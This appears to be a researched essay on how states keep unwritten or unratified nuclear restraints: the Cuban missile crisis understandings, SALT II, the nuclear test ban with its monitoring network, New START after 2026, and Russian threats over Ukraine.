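Supporters of the 2017 treaty wanted to remove the exception. The treaty bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. In the vote, 122 states were in favour, the Netherlands was against, and Singapore abstained. More than 70 states have since joined, none of them nuclear-armed. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join and would not accept any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law. If they keep objecting, they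 can avoid being bound by any customary rule that forms.

As with the pledge on satellite tests, the 2017 treaty's members are promising not to use weapons they do not have, so their number is weak evidence of restraint. The treaty could still matter if, as Tannenwald argues, international agreements make nuclear use harder to justify by adding forums in which a government would have to defend it. She also traces the taboo largely to peace movements and diplomacy, which advanced it despite consistent American resistance. If she is right, governments without nuclear weapons can influence those that have them, though it is hard to measure whether the treaty has had that effect.

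### Threats over Ukraine

On 3 January 2022 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states jointly affirmed "that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. President Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never experienced, and on 27 February he ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto a special alert. In September, with his troops retreating near Kharkiv, he said that he would use all available means to protect Russian territory and that he was not bluffing.

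Russia also made a more specific promise to Ukraine in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, under which Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked one of them in alliance with a nuclear-weapon state.

In November 2024 Russia widened the same exception in its nuclear doctrine. The 2020 version had allowed a nuclear response to conventional aggression that threatened the existence of the state. The new version requires only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus, and it treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. Putin approved it on 19 November, two days after news that Washington would let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia. Ukraine fired some the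 day Putin approved the doctrine, and Russia responded two days later with a new ballistic missile that carried no nuclear warhead.

Ukraine had also occupied part of Russia's Kursk region since August 2024, plainly challenging Russian territorial integrity, but Russia still did not use a nuclear weapon. Its threats did help make Western governments slower to send some weapons, so Moscow could benefit from threatening nuclear use without facing the consequences of carrying it out.

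For Russia, the costs of using nuclear weapons in Ukraine probably included an American military response, which Washington had warned of privately, and damage to relations with China, whose leader spoke publicly against nuclear threats in November 2022. A nuclear strike on scattered Ukrainian troops might also have achieved little. These reasons fit both the calculating and the reputational explanations. Unlike American leaders' private discussions from the 1950s, those of Russian leaders are not available, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them thought a strike would be wrong. But Putin threatened nuclear use openly and repeatedly, which is hard to reconcile with a taboo strong enough to make the subject unmentionable.

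### The three-power declaration of November 2026

Exactly two years after Putin approved the new doctrine, he met President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, in the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. They issued a "Declaration toward Peace", which repeats the sentence that the five powers used in 2022, according to Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026). The three also agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the governments' published versions of the declaration differ mainly in the order of the names.

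The sentence goes back to a 1982 address by President Reagan, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev put it in a joint statement at Geneva in 1985, which Mint credits with helping to prepare the way for the arms treaties of 1987 and 1991. The same words did not lead to treaties in 2022, so Gorbachev's wish for better relations probably mattered more in the 1980s than the wording did.

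The new declaration is a vague political commitment. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that it contains no deadline, negotiating format or promise of a treaty. The declaration addresses nuclear war but does not mention first use, so a government could argue that a single small strike on a country without nuclear weapons would not be a nuclear war. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use the weapons first, and in 2025 it again proposed that the five powers adopt this policy. Critics consider such a promise unenforceable. Xi called in Shenzhen for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, although China is expanding its arsenal and has not joined the treaty that prohibits them.

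*From declaration to feasibility*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calls the language modest but welcome. It proposes that the three countries start by notifying each other before certain missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China. China has rebuffed calls for more, but it chose to notify the United States and others before missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. This practice is more likely to become a written rule than non-use is, because giving notice is easy for China and does not weaken its threat to retaliate.

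The norm against nuclear use came before the texts about it and did not get its strength from them. Eisenhower was already complaining about it in 1953, 14 years before the first of the regional treaties. The nuclear powers have since accepted only texts that left them a way to use the weapons, and have refused the one that did not. They rely on the threat of nuclear use for their security, so they have a reason to keep the norm unwritten even if they intend to observe it. In Ukraine, Russia ignored the spirit of one statement and loosened its own written doctrine, but continued to hold back. The texts may still have made nuclear use harder to defend, as Tannenwald argues, but the restraint has so far survived when governments disregarded them.

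## How did secret understandings over Cuba hold for decades?

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a text for the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis, yet they kept its main terms for the rest of the Cold War. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed sites in Cuba where the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles. On 22 October President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

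On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that Soviet military specialists would have no reason to stay in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next day, in a broadcast message, he also asked the United States to withdraw its comparable missiles from Turkey. These were Jupiters, medium-range nuclear missiles stationed there under a NATO decision. Kennedy made two offers in reply but published only one immediately, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *“Black Saturday” Threatens a Calamity* (2026). In the public offer, which did not mention Turkey, he would lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion once the UN had arrangements to observe the removal of the weapons and keep others out.

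His brother Robert, the attorney general, took the other offer to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that night. Dobrynin (1962) reported to Moscow, in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, that the President saw no insurmountable difficulty over Turkey if that was the only obstacle, but that removing the missiles there would take four or five months under NATO procedures. The President could not mention the offer publicly, he wrote, because a unilateral announcement would split NATO, and only two or three other people in Washington knew of it. Robert Kennedy asked for an answer the next day and called this a request, not an ultimatum. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he had ordered his officers to dismantle the missiles in Cuba.

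The historian Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis Trading the Jupiters in Turkey*, calls President Kennedy's offer a "hedged promise". Khrushchev tried to make it firmer with a letter linking the Jupiters to Cuba, but Robert Kennedy returned the letter on 30 October. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, reported that Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding but would not exchange even the most confidential letters about it, because one might surface someday and wreck his political career. He offered his word instead, and pointed out that his brother had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw some American troops from Thailand. Dobrynin took the letter back because he thought refusing would only weaken the assurance. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

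The public promise not to invade Cuba was harder to settle. Fidel Castro, whom Khrushchev had not consulted, refused to admit the inspectors Kennedy had made a condition of the promise. On 11 December Khrushchev complained that he had already removed his missiles and Il-28 bombers, while the American promise was long-term and harder to demonstrate. He wanted both sides to register their commitments in documents at the UN. Kennedy replied that he also needed assurances that the weapons would stay out and that Cuba would not attack its neighbours. The negotiators never agreed on a wording, and the United States never made a formal pledge.

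### From a reminder to a submarine base

On 4 August 1970 Yuli Vorontsov, who was running the Soviet embassy while Dobrynin was away, brought Kissinger a note at the White House that complained about sabotage by Cuban exiles and asked the United States to keep to the understanding on Cuba. According to the American records in *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan*, published by the State Department, Kissinger asked Vorontsov what he thought the understanding was. Vorontsov took it to mean that the United States would not invade, and said that an oral confirmation would be enough.

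Nixon asked for the precise language of the understanding over Cuba. Kissinger's staff reviewed the 1962 letters and concluded that it was implicit and "never formally buttoned down". Their summary did not mention the Jupiter missiles, which suggests they did not know about the deal to remove them. Someone wrote on one copy of the summary that it was not going to the President.

On 7 August Kissinger gave Vorontsov the American answer. He said the United States would not use military force to change Cuba's government, and that it took the Soviet assurance to mean no offensive weapons of any kind, and no nuclear weapons, "on Cuban soil". He added, as a personal remark, that flights to Cuba by Soviet aircraft of a type able to carry nuclear bombs might be approaching the limit, and that Moscow should also keep naval activity in the Caribbean to a minimum. The two men did not write a joint version,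 and the phrase "on Cuban soil" did not literally cover ships at anchor.

Six weeks later, reconnaissance photographs showed a Soviet submarine tender, a ship that supplies and repairs submarines, moored in the Cuban bay of Cienfuegos. Barracks and a soccer field stood on an island nearby. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, noted that there were no baseball fields, which suggested that the Soviets had built the place for themselves and not for Cubans. Most of the work had taken about a month.

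The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that the base would help the Soviet Union as much as having about a third more missile submarines, because each submarine could spend longer within range of its targets. Kissinger thought the gain was marginal and the purpose political. Several officials pointed out that the United States had similar bases near the Soviet Union, including one at Holy Loch in Scotland.

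US officials also struggled to say which promise Moscow had broken. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, pointed out that the 1962 negotiators had dealt only with land-based missiles and the Il-28s. Kissinger agreed that the Soviet activity probably did not violate an international understanding. At a National Security Council meeting on 23 September, Nixon called the understanding "nebulous" and William Rogers, the secretary of state, called it "fuzzy". Yet both thought that storing nuclear weapons at Cienfuegos, ashore or afloat, would violate it.

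Nixon chose to be calm in public and tough in private. Congressional elections were six weeks away, and he feared that his opponents would seize on the issue. On 25 September the Defense Department released details of the Soviet activity, and that afternoon Kissinger saw Dobrynin. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger told Nixon he had explained to Dobrynin that Washington knew there was a base but had pretended to be unsure, so that Moscow could withdraw without a public confrontation. If the tender left, he had said, the United States would treat the whole affair as a training exercise.

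Dobrynin asked whether the Americans thought the Soviet Union had violated the 1962 understanding. Kissinger said he thought it had, although he had told colleagues the opposite six days earlier. But he called the question legalistic. He said the United States had taken drastic action in 1962 without any understanding to enforce, and nobody had meant to let sea-based missiles replace the land-based ones.

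Dobrynin delivered Moscow's reply on 6 October, denying that the Soviet Union was doing anything in Cuba that contradicted the understanding. He would not promise that Soviet submarines would never call at Cuban ports, but he said they would not do so in an operational capacity. Kissinger found the word "base" too ambiguous, so on 9 October he handed over a note setting out what the United States thought the limit excluded. The tender left Cienfuegos the next day. On 13 October the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union had always observed "the agreement reached in 1962" and was not building a military base in Cuba.

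According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of 13 October, Kissinger told officials that Nixon wanted no suggestion that the United States had forced Moscow to back down. Johnson thought they had made a major gain, because the Soviets now accepted that the understanding covered missile submarines. Another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, from later that month, records that Moscow agreed to treat the exchanges since August as part of the 1962 understanding but refused to accept Kissinger's list as he had written it.

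The two governments discussed where the limit lay only after eight years of compliance, when a dispute arose over a possible breach. They still ended with different versions of it, as the Soviet side accepted a rule against a base and the American side claimed a longer list of things that would amount to one. In Schelling's terms, the ban on missiles on the island had been a limit of kind, but a port visit differs from a base partly in degree, which encourages a navy to test how much it can do.

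The Soviet navy did test the understanding. An American assessment from November, *Status of Soviet Submarine Support Facilities at Cienfuegos, Cuba* (1970), concluded that the tender still in Cuban waters and the facilities ashore could resupply nuclear-powered submarines and give them limited maintenance. In December, Robinson's memorandum to Kissinger, *Cuba* (1970), reported fresh movements by the tender, a frigate and an oiler. A nuclear-powered attack submarine visited in February 1971. When the tender and more submarines headed for Cuba that May, Kissinger protested to Dobrynin, citing his note of the previous October, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. In 1972 a diesel ballistic-missile submarine called at a Cuban port. But the Soviet Union never set up a permanent base for missile submarines in Cuba.

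Moscow's reasons for trying are less certain. Kissinger thought it was testing how far it could expand, and he regarded the August note as a deception. One of his aides, William Hyland, expected Moscow to argue that two earlier naval visits, which had drawn no American protest, had set a precedent. *Memorandum From Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council Staff* suggests that American silence about the bomber flights might have looked like consent. These are American guesses about Soviet motives, and Sonnenfeldt called his own theories unprovable. The August note is about as consistent with an attempt to find the limit as with a deception.

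### What secrecy bought and what it cost

Secrecy let both governments retreat without admitting it. Kennedy could remove missiles from Turkey without seeming to sell out an ally, and in 1970 the Soviet Union could withdraw the tender from Cienfuegos while denying that a base had ever existed there. Secrecy also saved time. Khrushchev accepted Robert Kennedy's offer in less than a day, and the two sides largely settled the Cienfuegos dispute in under three weeks. A treaty would have needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which was very unlikely to approve a guarantee for Castro's government.

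A drawback of the secret understandings was that each side described the limit differently, depending on the audience. TASS called it an agreement, while Kissinger told the National Security Council that there had been only "a series of parallel statements". Officials drafted a firmer version for members of Congress. The CIA's *Talking Points for Congressional Briefing* stated that the Soviets had made their understanding clear in 1962 and had respected it until the base appeared. The same problem could arise with oral statements on AI by American and Chinese leaders, because each government writes its own summary.

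Few officials knew what their own government had promised. According to the minutes of the 23 September meeting, Kissinger told the council that there was no binding agreement and that the United States had never given additional pledges. He may have been referring to 1962, but the minutes do not mention the assurance he had given Vorontsov on 7 August. At the same meeting, Nixon wanted to stop restraining Cuban exiles from acting against Cuba and asked whether the navy could mine the harbour. If the council had decided to act, some of its members would not have known how recently the White House had renewed its promise.

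Secretary of State Rogers found out late about Kissinger's talks on Cuba. On 14 October he complained to Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, that he had spoken to Dobrynin and "looked foolish because he didn't know". Haldeman wrote this in his diary, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* reprints it. Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's own specialist on the Soviet Union, did not know about Cienfuegos when he warned in September that Washington was sending Moscow confusing signals.

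The Jupiter deal stayed hidden for much longer. Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, kept insisting that Robert Kennedy had given only an informal assurance, not a promise. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the first authoritative American admission came at a conference in Moscow in January 1989, when Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, conceded under pressure from Dobrynin that the deal had been explicit. Sorensen had also edited *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's book about the crisis, and had removed the evidence of an explicit deal. For a quarter of a century, Americans who studied the crisis could conclude that President Kennedy had won by standing firm, when he had also made a concession. Because Robert Kennedy refused to write the promise down, historians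 now depend heavily on the Soviet account of it in Dobrynin's cables.

### The brigade that Washington forgot

In August 1979 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had a combat brigade of 2,000 to 3,000 soldiers in Cuba. Senator Frank Church, who faced a difficult re-election campaign, made this public. President Carter called the status quo unacceptable, and many Americans assumed that Moscow had broken the 1962 understanding. A Time article on Kissinger's account of Cienfuegos suggested that the Russians might have attempted another deception.

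The Soviet government replied that the unit was a training centre that had been there since 1962. This was at least partly right, since Soviet ground troops had come to Cuba with the missiles and some had stayed. Kennedy had pressed Khrushchev to withdraw them but had not made this a condition of the settlement, and American analysts had tracked them for a while before losing interest. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, later complained that the intelligence agencies had forgotten about them.

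In October Carter let the brigade stay, accepting Soviet assurances that its role would not change, and announced more surveillance of Cuba. By then the dispute had weakened the case in the Senate for SALT II, a new treaty on nuclear missiles. A written agreement listing which Soviet forces could remain would probably have prevented the scare, but the agencies had also lost track of intelligence they once had.

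### Why there was never a treaty

Khrushchev wanted a formal text because he had already given up his missiles in exchange for a promise about the future. Kennedy had less reason to sign one, since it would have limited what he could do about Castro, and Castro's refusal of inspections gave him grounds to withhold it. By 1970 the Soviet government had stopped pressing for documents and was content with an oral statement.

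Each side could also check the other's compliance without inspectors. American aircraft, and later satellites, could photograph missile sites, and an invasion of Cuba would be impossible to hide. Neither side had much to gain from cheating. Missiles in Cuba mattered less to Moscow once it could strike the United States from Soviet territory and submarines, while an invasion would have meant a war for the United States and risked a Soviet response elsewhere. If either side had broken its promise, the other would also have been released from its own.

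The Jupiter promise did not need such conditions because trust had to last only six months. Once the missiles had left Turkey, the United States had kept its promise, and all that remained was to keep the secret. The limit on Cuba lasted through new leaders and new weapons, partly because it was vague enough for leaders to avoid a breach. In 1983 President Reagan claimed that the Soviet Union and Cuba had broken the agreement many times, but he did not act as though it had ended.

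The United States made its promise to the Soviet Union, which no longer exists. *Cuba's Coming Transition Can Unlock JFK Secrets* (Amandi and Morley, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the United States was cutting off Cuba's oil supplies and discussing the possible departure of Cuba's president. Economic pressure does not break a promise about military force. If the United States used force, Cuba could argue that Kennedy's public statements were binding, much as Ihlen's oral assurance bound Norway. But Kennedy made his assurance conditional on inspections that Cuba refused.

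## Why do states keep treaties that are not in force?

The promises over Cuba held without an agreed text, and rival states have also kept to detailed treaties that had no legal force. The United States and the Soviet Union did so for seven years with a treaty on nuclear missiles, and nearly every state has done so since 1996 with a ban on nuclear tests. Russia offered to do the same with New START, which expired in February 2026, but the United States has not agreed.

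### SALT II, 1979–86

President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked senators to set the treaty aside. President Reagan later claimed that it had been heading for defeat anyway (Reagan Library, 1986).

The treaty allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling later to 2,250. It set lower ceilings for the most dangerous missiles, which could each drop several warheads on separate targets. The 1987 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) shows how close the United States was to these ceilings at the end of 1986.

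| What the ceiling covered | Ceiling | American total, end of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based missiles with several warheads | 820 | 550 |
| Those, plus submarine launchers for such missiles | 1,200 | 1,190 |
| Those, plus bombers carrying cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,321 |

In 1980 Carter announced that the United States would comply with SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Reagan had long denounced the treaty, but in May 1982 he promised not to "undercut" existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. His promise also covered the 1972 interim agreement, which had expired in 1977. These political commitments went well beyond a signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose.

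The United States and the Soviet Union observed only part of SALT II. The Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers when it signed, and would have had to remove about 250 of them if the treaty had entered into force. It did not make those cuts, and the United States held it to 2,504 instead, so the two governments were observing a freeze rather than the reductions they had negotiated.

For the first few years, the freeze required the United States to give up almost nothing. *Why to Comply*, in The New Republic, pointed out that the country did not reach a SALT II limit until 1985, when the submarine Alaska was due to go to sea with 24 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. The Los Angeles Times (1985) calculated that this would put the United States 14 over the ceiling of 1,200. An older Poseidon submarine carried 16, so Reagan had one, the Sam Rayburn, dismantled. A year later, the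 Navy retired two more, the Nathan Hale and the Nathaniel Greene, to make room under the ceiling for the next new submarine, the Nevada. The Nathaniel Greene had already been badly damaged when it ran aground in the Irish Sea.

In July 1986 a British minister told Parliament that the Soviet Union, too, had withdrawn older weapons as new ones came in, to stay within the limits (Hansard, 1986). By then Soviet forces were within a few launchers of the ceilings of 820 and 1,200. Reagan argued that the treaty had achieved little, since the number of Soviet warheads had grown from about 7,000 to over 9,000 since 1979. Supporters replied that without the treaty the Soviet Union could have added many more, because its missiles were large enough to carry them.

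### Disputes over compliance and the breach of 1986

By April 1986 the Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of 18 violations of arms agreements, seven of them of SALT II, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. The main disputes concerned three matters:

- **A new missile.** SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based missile. Washington said that the Soviet SS-25 was a second, while Moscow called it a modernised SS-13. The treaty let a modernised missile carry 5% more weight than its predecessor, and an American report put the SS-25's increase at 50%, according to Gertz (1986).
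- **Encrypted test data.** Soviet missiles radioed their flight data in code during tests, which made it harder for the United States to check what they could carry.
- **The total.** Washington counted 18 to 40 more Soviet launchers and bombers than the 2,504 allowed. Moscow denied ever exceeding the figure.

The administration also charged that a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that it did. The SALT II charges are harder to judge because they depended on technical definitions and American estimates. Washington and Moscow discussed them in a standing commission set up in 1972, but did not resolve them.

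Reagan's advisers were divided over whether to keep observing the limits. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted to abandon them because of Soviet cheating, while the secretary of state, George Shultz, wanted to keep them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made no recommendation because they considered the question political rather than military. America's NATO allies strongly favoured compliance, and 52 senators wrote to Reagan in support of it.

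On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. He still retired two Poseidon submarines, saying that they were too expensive to overhaul. This kept the United States within the limits for another six months and gave the Soviet Union a last chance to change its conduct. The next limit the United States would reach was the combined limit of 1,320 on missile launchers and bombers carrying cruise missiles. It had 1,190 launchers, so it could have 130 of these bombers before exceeding the limit.

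The 131st B-52 fitted for cruise missiles landed at an air base in Texas on 28 November 1986. It carried only the fittings for 12 missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. Although the SALT II limit depended on counting aircraft, there was still some doubt about when it was broken. SIPRI thought the bomber had put the United States over the ceiling on 12 November, when workers pushed it out of its hangar. Alton Keel, Reagan's acting national security adviser, told him in a memorandum that the date on which the bomber became operational was "somewhat arbitrary", and proposed one that would avoid NATO meetings in early December.

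Gorbachev called the breach a major mistake. On 5 December his government said it would abide by the treaty "for the time being", although the American decision gave it every ground to consider itself free. Washington replaced the agreed ceilings with a looser promise. Reagan's *National Security Decision Directive 260* (1987) recorded that the United States would not deploy more strategic launchers and bombers, or more warheads on ballistic missiles, than the Soviet Union unless the threat changed significantly. The two countries did not sign another treaty limiting these weapons until 1991.

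Reagan gave Soviet violations as his main reason for exceeding the SALT II limits, but the timing probably depended on which submarines he would have had to give up to comply. He had made the same complaints in June 1985 and still dismantled the submarine Sam Rayburn. In May 1986 he retired two submarines that the Navy had long planned to scrap. In November, staying within the limits would have meant giving up more submarines that the Pentagon now wanted to overhaul, and his advisers unanimously chose to keep them.

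### The ban on nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It prohibits nuclear explosions of any size anywhere, including underground tests, which the 1963 treaty had allowed. It enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can hold it up for everyone. These states had nuclear weapons, or the potential to make them, when governments drew up the list.

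*Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as of November 2026. Of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, 35 have done so.

| Position | States among the 44 |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified, then withdrew ratification | Russia |
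| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American legal position. It remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did.

The United States, Russia and Britain stopped nuclear testing before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China continued until 1996 and stopped shortly before they signed. In this case the treaty recorded a practice that three of the five powers had already adopted and extended it to the other two.

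Three states have tested nuclear weapons since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and none of them had signed it. India and Pakistan each conducted a series of tests in May 1998 and then declared moratoriums, which they have kept. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. No signatory has openly tested since the treaty opened, although signature alone gives a state few duties and the United States has said that it does not intend to ratify. Governments disagree about whether such a statement releases a signatory from those duties.

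### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The treaty provides for 337 stations and laboratories around the world to detect explosions. Seismic stations record shocks in the ground, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low sounds in the air, and the remaining stations, supported by laboratories, check for radioactive particles and gases. More than 90% of the network is ready, even though the organisation that runs it is officially still preparing for the treaty to take effect.

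Robert Floyd, head of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, described the work of its monitoring network to Elena Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, an interview in Kommersant. Russia hosts 32 of the network's facilities and has kept sending their data to Vienna since it withdrew its ratification of the treaty. The network was designed to detect an explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere on Earth and can now detect one of 500 tonnes, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

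The network cannot do all the verification the treaty provides for. For explosions below 500 tonnes, governments are supposed to clear up doubts by consulting each other and, if that fails, by sending inspectors to the site. Floyd's organisation has been practising such an inspection in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, but it cannot carry out a real one until the treaty is in force.

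### The charge against China

On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests. A year later neither the United States nor Russia had carried out a confirmed explosive test, although Trump had accused both Russia and China of testing.

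In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details of the American charge against China, saying it had set off a nuclear explosion near its old test site at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. He cited a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 and said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. He also said that China had muffled the shock, a technique that had already troubled the test-ban talks of the late 1950s. China denied breaking its moratorium.

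Floyd's organisation answered that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart that day, both far below 500 tonnes and more than 100 kilometres from the test site. It could not establish their cause from its data alone, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). In the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, reported that data from other civilian networks, including the Norwegian institute NORSAR, were also inconclusive.

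The public evidence does not establish the charge, though it could be true, since the United States may have unpublished intelligence. An inspection might have settled the matter, but inspections depend on a treaty that neither the United States nor China has ratified. Inspectors would also have needed to arrive soon after the event, not six years later.

The accusation matters because testing "on an equal basis" makes American restraint depend on what Washington believes other states are doing. Yeaw argued that the United States is at "an intolerable disadvantage" if its adversaries test and it does not. Kimball replied that even a proven Chinese test would not justify an American one, which would probably lead other states to test. The United States has conducted more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, so it probably has less to learn from another round than China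 does. Kimball proposed that the nuclear powers agree to voluntary checks at each other's test sites until the treaty enters into force. Campaigners had suggested this in 2005, but some governments thought it premature.

### New START after February 2026

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. It entered into force in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In 2021 the two governments extended it for five years, using the only extension it allowed.

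Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. It stopped exchanging data, and the United States responded in kind. The treaty's last three years were therefore close to informal restraint, because the limits still applied but neither side supplied the data to confirm compliance. Inspections had ended, so American officials relied on national technical means. They concluded that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*.

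On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Axios, citing three sources, reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi were close to a deal to keep observing it. The arms-control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described this as a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

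Putin's spokesman confirmed that the two sides had discussed such an understanding. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then told parliament that Russia would keep to the treaty's limits only as long as the United States did. He thought the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them. Twelve days after the spokesman's confirmation, Yeaw denied that there was any "gentlemen's agreement" and added that the limits no longer bound the United States.

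The Russian and American accounts can both be true if the negotiators discussed a deal that neither president approved. The result resembles Reagan's policy on SALT II, except that only Russia has made a public conditional promise. The United States has made none and may or may not be showing restraint.

By August the two sides were not talking about it, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the expiry on an American wish to expand quickly, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The United States complains that the treaty left out China and Russia's many short-range nuclear weapons. In October the Kremlin called the absence of any treaty extremely dangerous and repeated that Washington had not answered its offer, according to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống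 nguy hiểm* (2026). The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in November included no plans for arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

There appear to be no public figures for what either side has deployed since the treaty expired. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated how many warheads each could add to its existing forces.

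| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more, slowly | About 400 more |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 more, over many months | 200 to 300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800, hundreds of them within days or weeks | Hundreds, fairly quickly |

If both sides did all of this, which the federation considers highly unlikely, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. Loading the bombers would be quickest, but it would make the weapons more vulnerable to accidents and terrorists. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on New START, told the Senate in February 2026 that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if Washington abandoned the limits first. That gives the United States a reason to hold back even without a promise.

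### Why comply without being bound?

SALT II and New START contain numbers that rivals would be very unlikely to reach through tacit bargaining, because 1,320 and 1,550 do not stand out in the way that "no gas" does. Negotiators had to choose these figures and define what counted towards them. Once the treaty texts had set these focal points, governments could keep to them informally, without ratifying or renewing anything.

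Four reasons might explain why governments comply.

| | SALT II | Test ban | New START since expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Both sides made conditional promises | No signatory has openly tested | Russia has made a conditional promise; the United States has not |
| Cost of compliance | Low until 1986 | Low for states with long test records | Rising, as the United States plans for China too |
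| Verification | Satellites could count launchers | Reliable above about 500 tonnes | Launchers visible; warheads much harder to count |
| Hope of a treaty in force | Almost none after 1980 | Faint, but it keeps the network running | Talk of a new treaty with China |

Every promise was conditional on reciprocity, but an apparent violation did not automatically end it. Reagan kept to SALT II for more than a year after first accusing the Soviet Union of violating it, and when he stopped, the Soviet Union said it would continue for a while. Both governments tolerated some cheating, or what they believed was cheating, while the arrangement still suited them.

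The burden of compliance fits the timing of the SALT II breach better than reciprocity does, and it also helps explain why the test ban has lasted. The powers that stopped testing in the 1990s had already gathered a great deal of data, and they now maintain their weapons with computer simulations and small experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. North Korea, which had no such data and had not signed the test ban treaty, tested until it had a working bomb.

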